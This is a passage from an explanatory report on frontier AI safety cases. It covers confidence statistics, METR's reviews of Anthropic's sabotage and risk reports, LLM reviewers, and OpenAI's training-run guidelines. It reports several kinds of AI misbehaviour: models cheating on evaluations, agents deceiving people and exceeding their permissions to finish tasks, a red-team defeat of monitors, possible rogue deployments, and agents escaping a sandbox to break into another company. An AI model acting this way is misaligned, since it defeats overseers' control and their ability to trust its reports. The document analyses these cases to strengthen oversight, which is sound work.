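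Independent reasons are more useful for strengthening a single subclaim, provided they really are independent. In the table's example, software testing gives 95% confidence and automated code analysis gives 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose only a 90% chance that the two methods are different enough, which reduces the combined figure from 99.5% to 89.5%, lower than the confidence from testing alone. The calculation is too harsh because it gives no credit if the methods turn out to be too similar, but it shows how much can depend on assuming independence.

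### What 300 failures can show

A developer may hope to get its confidence figures directly from tests. Suppose Model M tries 300 times to sabotage simulated equipment and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. So 300 failures would be surprising if the true success rate were above 1%.

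The same reasoning works for any number of trials, n. The highest success rate, p, that leaves at least a 5% chance of no successes satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. This doesn't quite mean you can be 95% sure that the rate is below 3/n, because that also depends on what you believed before the test.

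With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%, which isn't very reassuring. If Model M succeeded 1% of the time, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Subclaim 4, which covers these attacks, has an annual limit of 0.00005. Lowering the bound on the success rate per attempt to that figure would take 60,000 trials without a success, and the annual risk would still depend on how many people tried and how much damage they did.

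The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and tests of AI models rarely are. The 300 attempts might be 30 repeats of ten tasks. If a broken tool makes one task impossible, the model fails it all 30 times, and the last 29 failures add almost no evidence. In the extreme case, where repeating a task adds no evidence at all, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

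The trials must also represent real use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that tests of nuclear systems have to follow the pattern of demands that the system will face in service. Someone attacking an AI model can choose that pattern, and will look for the one prompt or tool that the testers missed. The tests must also be run on the actual software, and the results must be marked reliably. If Model M's automatic marker overlooks an unusual but successful attack, the developer could record 300 failed attacks when only 299 failed.

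Bloomfield and Rushby add that even "passed N tests" is too vague, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts its failures. Model M's developer should therefore report every series of tests, including any it abandoned after a bad result.

### When the claim might be false

Suppose that after more work, the developer is 99% confident that the annual cyber risk is at most 0.0002, half the limit of 0.0004. There is still a 1% chance that the risk is higher than 0.0002, and the developer has not said how high it would be in that case.

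Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula for combining the two possibilities. Multiply the claimed risk by the confidence in the claim, then add the doubt multiplied by the highest risk there could be if the claim is false. With no evidence about that second risk, the most pessimistic assumption is that severe harm would be certain within the year. The calculation is then:

0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010198

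The worst-case bound is therefore about 0.0102, or roughly 1 in 100, which is about 25 times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so the bound would still be 0.01 even if the developer reduced the claimed risk to zero.

Severe harm probably wouldn't be certain if the claim were false. For example, a risk of 0.0003 would make the claim false but would still be within the limit. However, the developer has to justify any less pessimistic figure, and the result depends heavily on that figure.

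| Highest annual chance of severe harm if the claim is false | Upper bound on the overall risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0102 |
| 10% | 0.0012 |
| 2% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.0003 |

The developer can therefore stay within its limit if it shows that the chance of severe harm is no more than about 2% even when its main argument is wrong. It might restrict the most dangerous features to vetted customers, so that a mistaken test result would expose fewer people to harm. Otherwise it would need about 99.98% confidence in the original claim, and it is hard to imagine what evidence about a new AI model could justify that. For Model M, a second line of defence is probably a better use of money than another round of tests.

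### Are the numbers worth having?

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway published a critical study of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases. They altered the proposals' own examples and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, showed that every method could give implausible results. They also found that the proposals usually illustrated their methods with examples rather than testing them in experiments or against historical records. Barrett and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to decide whether to use a critical system.

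Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could capture the evidence for a claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the problems Graydon and Holloway found, partly because they check the logic separately before calculating anything. This is an advantage, since a calculation can't fix a bad argument. But nobody appears to have shown that the method can predict which systems will fail, and handling a known set of awkward examples doesn't show that it can.

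Estimating probabilities can reveal weak points in a case even when the final number is poor. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of software testing, using probabilities they admit were "plucked from the air". In their Bayesian network, a diagram that records how each probability depends on others, faulty software passes the tests 33% of the time, largely because the method for judging test results is unreliable. If the engineers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, the figure drops to 13%. Neither percentage is credible in itself, but a team that did this would learn to examine how it judges results before running more tests.

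Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people understood a "fair chance" of success differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, which contributed to the failure. But before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious worries about how some seals would behave in the cold. The people who produce a number usually know how rough it is, while those who read it in a summary may not. Teams should use numbers freely in working papers, but be much more careful about giving a single confidence figure to whoever makes the decision.

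### Reporting confidence in Model M

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers a chart with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, agreement among experts and calculated confidence. They also advise stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of avoiding it, because "a 10% chance of harm" makes people more cautious than "a 90% chance of no harm".

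The chart would still need a few sentences of explanation. For Model M's cyber claim, they might read as follows (the details are invented):

> We are most confident in subclaims 1 and 2, because we have tested the security measures and alarms by trying to defeat them. We are less confident in subclaim 4 because, although Model M failed all 300 simulated attacks, these covered only ten tasks. Subclaim 5 is the weakest because we could take up to twelve days to notice and stop a new kind of attack, and we have no argument covering attacks that do severe harm sooner. Subclaims 2, 3 and 5 all depend on the same monitoring team.

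Under Assurance 2.0, the open question about fast attacks leaves subclaim 5 unsupported, so the whole cyber claim is unsupported too. If the developer had reported only that it was 85% confident, a decision-maker could easily have approved the release without hearing about the problem.

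## Reviewing a case someone else wrote

Model M's developer has finished its case, and an outside reviewer now has to judge it. The reviewer didn't choose the claim, knows less about Model M than its developer does, and may have only a few weeks. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Specialists call extracting an argument from that much material "industrial archaeology". Reviewers who have to do it may comment mainly on the presentation.

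### A reviewer's procedure

Yu and colleagues summarise four steps for reviewers from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation. Each step takes more expertise than the one before. First, the reviewer finds the claims and the evidence and works out how they connect. Second, the reviewer looks for structural faults, such as a circular argument or an unsupported claim. Third, the reviewer checks that the wording is clear and complete enough to judge. Finally, the reviewer asks whether the reasons are convincing and looks for defeaters.

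It makes sense to review a frontier AI case in roughly this order, adding a search for missing hazards and a separate verdict on the conclusion. Subclaim 3 in Model M's case, about the attacks Model M can help with, is a good one to practise on. The details below are invented.

The reviewer starts by restating the argument and asking the developer to correct it. The restatement might be, "The filter blocks most harmful requests. An attacker might get past it by trying often enough, but the developer checks the identity of everyone who opens an account and closes any account that keeps trying. So no attacker gets enough attempts." If the developer objects, the reviewer has found a misunderstanding early.

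The reviewer then assumes that every document is accurate and asks whether the claim would follow. Here it wouldn't, because the developer checks the person who opens an account, and an attacker could buy accounts from people who passed. More identity records wouldn't fix this. The reviewer can find this kind of gap without access to the developer's systems, so it makes sense to look for one before taking a week to check the records.

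When reviewers check the evidence, they should choose which records to look at. If one identity check in twenty was faulty, a random sample of 60 would include at least one faulty check about 95% of the time, while 60 records picked by the developer might include none.

To check for missing hazards, the reviewer should list possible routes to severe harm before reading the developer's list, because reading that list first makes it harder to think of others.

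At the end, the reviewer records two verdicts, one on the conclusion and one on the reasoning. Suppose the reviewer thinks the risk in subclaim 3 is below its limit, but only because all nine attacks need equipment that few criminals own, which the developer never mentioned. The reviewer should write that the conclusion is probably right, that the argument doesn't establish it, and that the risk is low because few criminals own the equipment. If the review just said "agree", the developer might reuse the faulty argument for its next model, which could help with attacks that need no equipment.

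### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments and published separate verdicts on the conclusions and the reasoning.

The first review was a practice run. Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend, once its models passed a capability threshold they had not yet reached. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a practice version of that case, covering the models of summer 2025. Because it was written as a risk report rather than a safety case, a reviewer could assess whether Anthropic had judged the risk correctly but had no stated limit to compare the risk with.

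Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine routes, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or influencing decisions in a major government. It also made three claims that, if true, would reduce the risk on every route: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

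For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its internal teams, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that the model was below the company's threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, and that METR knew about any surprising feature that would substantially affect what the model could do.

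The checklist led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because Anthropic used that reasoning as evidence of what the model was up to, and training pressure can make it a less faithful record. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider could hardly have found this mistake by reading the report alone.

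METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to compare those answers with what the employees believed. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this was a weak check because it managed only one interview before publishing. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

METR rated each major claim on the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. It agreed with the main conclusion, although it found significant issues with both the analysis and the information. Three objections counted as significant:

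- Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning applied to complex tasks, but a model might need only very simple reasoning to conceal a bad aim.
- Opus 4 might have recognised that it was being tested more often than Anthropic allowed for, which would weaken the tests of its goals.
- For some routes, Anthropic judged how complicated sabotage would have to be without explaining how it reached that judgement.

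The first two objections are about sufficiency. Every test result in the report could be accurate and the doubts would remain.

METR also rejected a piece of evidence that seemed to help Anthropic. The report treated how easily people could manipulate Opus 4 as a sign of its limited ability. METR thought this was barely evidence, which seems right, since a capable system can still be easy to fool.

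An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues write that the reviews led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. The exercise also supported changes to training meant to keep a model's reasoning faithful and easy to monitor. Bowman and colleagues don't accept every criticism, and they chose to publish before everyone agreed.

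Anthropic had also asked METR to comment on the redactions in the public version. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. The only ones that affected its assessment concerned differences between models, such as how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public report what kind of information it had shared.

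METR agrees in its summary that the risk is "low", but later agrees that it is "very low". It gives no number for either term, so a reader can't tell whether the difference is deliberate.

### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It claimed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophes that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable. There were now eight routes and four general claims:

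1. Anthropic's training practices were relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals.
2. Its tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Limits on the model's abilities would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under the existing safeguards.

Claim 2 is worth little without claim 3. If a model could hide its goals from the tests, finding nothing would show nothing.

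For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a version of the report that included the five passages it planned to remove, along with the draft of another internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion and with claims 2 and 4, mostly agreed with claim 1, and rated themselves "uncertain" about claim 3.

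One of their two main objections was that the tests might not be sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected its behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison was rough, because the two sets of runs used different infrastructure and checks for cheating. Cheating on a software task is also very different from planning a catastrophe, but the findings did show that the tests could miss misbehaviour.

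The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR also noticed that the new report left out an assumption from the pilot report. Anthropic's conclusion in the pilot report had depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards. The new report still included sabotage at other developers as one of the eight routes. A reviewer who had read only the new report could easily have missed the omission, so it helps to compare each case with the previous one.

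In private answers to METR, Anthropic said that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments. A good reviewer has to make both updates, though developers may find this discouraging.

Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the 3 March version separately. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic's case for claim 1 had dealt almost entirely with one stage of training, although dangerous goals might also arise at other stages. The other was that the report hadn't set out clearly enough which abilities sabotage would require. METR now agreed fully with claim 1 and found the analysis for it sufficient, but remained uncertain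 about claim 3.

In a post introducing the two reviews, METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original version. This is a good habit, because someone who read only the later review would learn which problems remained, but not how many the developer had failed to catch on its own.

### The survey of sixteen employees

The same survey had a much larger role in another Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report. There, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low, because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and so couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research, the field it understood best, as an early warning for the others.

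Most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the first step relied mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked employees in the survey whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

Five of them had originally answered differently, with three thinking it likely and two thinking it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In its first review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. While working on the research section, METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen negative answers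 and one missing.

To let METR check the section, Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises several objections to the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance. An employee who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so the survey would have produced a unanimous "unlikely" even if all sixteen employees had put the chance at 40%.

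METR also thought the framing might have nudged people towards low estimates of the model's ability. One heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so nobody would have found out if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had read only summaries of them.

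Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument's higher-level claims. Anthropic hadn't explained why AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous work in biology. It had also ruled out only complete automation, and METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this kind of research and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field.

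Like the sabotage report, the review has two versions. The updated one reflects changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would make clear that one employee had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. On that basis, METR removed one significant issue and one minor one. It didn't change its verdict on the reasoning, because the changes would only make the description of the survey more accurate, and the survey itself would still be weak.

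| Anthropic's argument | METR on the conclusion | METR on the reasoning | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Agrees | Mostly clear, with some overconfidence about the tests | Corrected its account of training pressure and revised the threats |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Agrees | Several weak subclaims | Strengthened the case for claim 1 |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Agrees | Inadequate to establish the conclusion | Expected to correct its account of the survey |

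Anyone reading only the second column would think Anthropic had passed three times in a row. The third column gets worse with each row. This may be partly because the models were improving, which makes it harder to argue that they are too weak to be dangerous.

In both 2026 reviews, METR agreed partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a review written after release, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. If a developer wants a review to inform its release decision, the case has to be good enough without that evidence.

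### An assessment built from scratch

Someone who reviews a developer's case has to work with most of the developer's choices. Anthropic decided which model to write about, which routes to examine and what evidence to offer first. METR could object to those choices, but it still spent most of its time on the questions Anthropic had chosen.

METR chose the questions for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used AI agents within the company. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

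METR concluded that the AI systems plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

This doesn't contradict METR's agreement that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because a small rogue deployment that the company can find and stop isn't a catastrophe. However, someone who read only Anthropic's report would learn that the risk was very low without learning of METR's finding that the first step towards serious trouble might already be possible.

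METR also chose different evidence. In its reviews, it had criticised Anthropic's reliance on artificial scenarios, and it gave them little weight in its own assessment. It looked instead at real incidents that companies had published or privately reported, cheating in its own evaluations, and agents' performance on real work. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

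One METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, to test the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. This result alone understates the monitoring, because nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and planning. A model does much of its planning in written reasoning that monitors can read, and METR judged that with similar oversight the researcher would have been caught almost immediately. A reviewer working from documents could have learned what the monitors were supposed to do, but probably not how well they withstood a determined person.

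Assessing a whole company also avoids a timing problem. Developers usually assess a model when they release it to the public, but their own staff may already have been using it for some time. METR thinks assessing a company at regular intervals is much more promising for risks from misalignment.

An independent assessment still depends on what the companies choose to show. METR also wrote this one itself, and it was METR that described the report as the most rigorous independent assessment so far, so someone else now has to review METR's work as METR reviewed Anthropic's. An independent assessment doesn't replace the developer's case either. The developer knows most about its own systems, and if it never has to write down why it thinks they are safe, outsiders will have trouble finding the mistakes in its thinking. It would be best to have both, with the independent team listing the risks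 before it reads the developer's list.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviews take a lot of skilled labour, and AI might be able to do some of it. Yu and colleagues tested four language models on four assurance cases written by people in the car industry, medicine and computing. Each case had between 24 and 76 elements, which is tiny compared with a 500-page safety case.

The models reviewed each case four times, once for each step in the standard's procedure. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest described the task, the second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included a fifth case with a finished review as an example. The researchers ran each combination five times, which produced 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 960 reviews.

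One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three qualities. A review was informative if it explained its points concretely, coherent if it didn't invent things, and useful if it would help whoever had to improve the case. The table shows the average scores for the most detailed prompt.

| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
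| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.53 |

Every model scored best for being informative and worst for being useful. The reviews were detailed and specific, but much of the detail wouldn't have helped anyone. With the simplest prompt, overall scores were much worse, between 2.92 and 3.59.

In the safety case for a drug pump, two different goals had the same label, G3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both were unsupported when only one was. All four models sometimes overlooked goals that the authors had left unfinished. GPT-4.1 once found every duplicated label in the drug pump case, but none of the models did this consistently. A short computer program could do it without mistakes. The models also criticised cases for relying on documents that the researchers hadn't given them, whereas a human reviewer would have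 asked for the documents.

The models also graded the cases. Their average grades were similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but their agreement on individual grades was close to chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A developer who asked four models for a grade would be wrong to be reassured by the average.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but can't replace them. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The study also lacked an answer key listing the real faults in each case, a weakness that newer models are less likely to fix. Its scores therefore reflect how good a review seemed to one informed reader. A better test would plant known faults in sound cases and count how many each model found. Those faults should include missing hazards, because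 a model given only the document has little to help it find them.

For now, Model M's reviewer could reasonably use a language model to list claims that lack evidence and suggest objections. The reviewer would then check each one. The reviewer should be wary of using Model M itself, which might miss the same problems as its developer's tests.

### Independence, access and pay

A reviewer paid by the developer has a reason to be gentle, because the developer decides whether to hire them again. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept free use of companies' models, which it needs for its research as well as its evaluations. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but a reviewer that will want access to a company's future models still has some reason to stay on good terms with that company.

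Control over publication matters at least as much. METR works under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read all three reviews before publication. Anthropic asked for no changes to the pilot review. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed, and said the edit didn't affect its major conclusions.

Anthropic also had the right to veto both 2026 reviews. It didn't use this right, but a veto can distort the record even when every published review is honest, because readers never see the ones a company blocks. Anthropic partly guarded against this by allowing METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not stop publication, which seems like the minimum for a review the public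 is supposed to rely on.

The developer may also be able to decide whether a review happens. Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, could have asked for an external review but had not. METR's criticisms of the February report may have made a new review more valuable, but nothing obliged anyone to commission one.

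Embedding an evaluator in the company, as METR did with its researcher at Anthropic, solves some of these problems but creates others. An embedded evaluator can look at the systems directly and hear what staff say when they aren't preparing an answer for a reviewer. But the company still decides who is let in and what they can access, and after a few months an evaluator may start to share the company's assumptions. It would help to rotate evaluators and to let them report to someone outside the company without asking permission.

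### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains that it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could presumably comply by saying so.

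Critics consider this too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites the expert report that preceded the law. That report warned that transparency alone is insufficient and pointed to tobacco companies that misled the public despite the available evidence. The advocacy group fears that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Disclosure can also miss errors. For example, the published summary of Anthropic's survey misreported one of the sixteen answers, and METR found out only by asking for more information.

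Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of the law in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The idea is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. They call the law a critical first step, but say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

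It may be hard to find enough qualified, independent reviewers because the field is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, for example, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though there is nothing improper in either move.

California has also begun to regulate the reviewers. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and another that creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A register can exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but it can't ensure that the developer answers follow-up questions. METR learned about the training pressure and the missing survey answer from its exchanges with Anthropic, not from the reports.

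Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Singer and colleagues list its framework among those inspired by California's. A compulsory audit removes the developer's choice about whether anyone checks its work, but the audit's value will depend on what the auditor has to examine. If the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own policy, a developer whose policy calls for a staff survey could pass by producing one, even if the survey's lowest possible answer was "less than 50%".

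Yearly audits are also slow compared with how often developers release models. METR spent about ten weeks on the pilot review and about nine on the automated research section, and each covered one kind of risk from one company. A developer could release Model M a month after one audit and replace it before the next. Annual audits are probably better suited to checking what changes slowly, such as whether the monitors work and whether employees can safely report problems, but someone still has to review the case for each model before its release.

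## Acting on the case and keeping it current

The most serious problem in Model M's case, which the developer already knew about, is that it has no argument covering cyberattacks that do severe harm before anyone can stop them. Someone now has to decide whether to hold back the release because of this, while customers wait and competitors release their own models. The decision will be easier to make well if the developer wrote down the rules for it before anyone knew the review's findings.

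### Tying the case to a decision

The developer should record what the decision is, who may approve it, who may refuse it, which findings rule out approval and when the approval ends. Model M's rules might read as follows (the details are invented):

> This case supports only the decision to release Model M version 1.2 to the public during 2027. The chief executive may approve the release if the head of safety and the head of security both agree in writing. Nobody may approve it while any subclaim is unsupported. The approval ends on 31 December 2027. If an event in the attached table occurs before then, we will take the action listed there.

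The third sentence is decisive for now because subclaim 5 is unsupported. The developer can look for a better argument or make a narrower claim, such as one that covers releasing Model M only to a few hundred vetted customers.

Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, senior staff in the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee looks like a stronger check because its four members can halt a release, but its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether they had ever done so, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. The committee could publish a yearly count of refusals and delays without revealing its discussions, which it may have good reasons to keep private.

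In the policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers also commit to halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. Defining "insufficient" before there is a product to sell is harder than making that commitment.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task got difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between the two. OpenAI was right not to let the improvement make up for the failure. But unless a developer publishes its bar, outsiders can't tell whether it lowered that bar to release the next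 model.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

A developer can also require a safety case before it trains a model. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for writing a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and automatic graders reward the attempts that score well.

The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes three technical areas that the case should cover:

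- **Alignment training.** People and AI agents look for flaws in the training tasks that would let the model score well by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. The Indian Express adds that graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions from the people and programs that monitor it.
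- **Containment.** The team secures the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model runs, and the computers that host it. It keeps attacking both to find gaps, and stores records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors must catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. Staff have a fixed time to acknowledge a high-priority alert, and if nobody does, the run pauses automatically.

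Once the training team has written the case, another team member writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar document, a countercase, but want a separate team to write it. A dissenter who shares a manager with the training team may hesitate to recommend cancelling the run. The training team could also respond to an objection without resolving it, so the people who approve the run should read both the dissent report and the response.

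Those people include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers independently has a 70% chance of spotting it. If any one reviewer can stop the run, the chance that it is stopped is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If two have to agree, the chance is about 78%. Vetoes also block more sound runs: if each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case, individual vetoes would stop about 27% of sound runs, compared with about 3% if two had to agree.

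Individual vetoes are probably worth the delays they cause, because a delay mostly costs the company money, while a flawed run may harm outsiders. But the reviewers have to examine the case separately. If all three rely on the same two-page summary, they will tend to miss the same flaw. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

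The senior leaders responsible for a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company considers both in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to care about the case, but also a reason to avoid calling something an incident. It would help to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards block it, as thezvi suggests.

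The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check that the case is valid. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Transluce, an outside organisation, see safety case documents while assessing OpenAI's alignment tests. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that month, but none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An auditor could therefore find a case convincing without learning whether staff had followed it.

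OpenAI describes matching the rigour of safety cases in older industries as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. According to thezvi, even a company that followed every guideline would lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines are still a clear improvement on waiting until after training to decide whether the model is safe to sell.

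### An assumption that failed

The guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. To use this plan, the developer must know which runs depend on which assumptions.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case for that test might have relied on the assumption that the agents couldn't reach the internet. The table shows what the case's author would have had to record about this assumption and then revise. The entries are invented, except for the assumption's failure.

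| Entry | Before the test | After the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The agents can't reach the internet. | False. |
| Evidence | Network settings, and a failed escape attempt by an older model | The older model's failure says little about newer ones, so the team must test the sandbox with its strongest models. |
| Claims that depend on it | The agents can't harm outsiders, so it is safe to run them with reduced safeguards. | Unsupported until the team has other protections. |
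| Sign that it is false | Any connection to an outside address | Also any unexpected message between agents or unusual use of a shared service |
| Other work that depends on it | Every job in the same computing cluster | Pause each job until someone has checked it. |

The last row matters because other jobs may share the fault. After the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then checked jobs individually before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A developer that had already filled in the last row could do this much faster.

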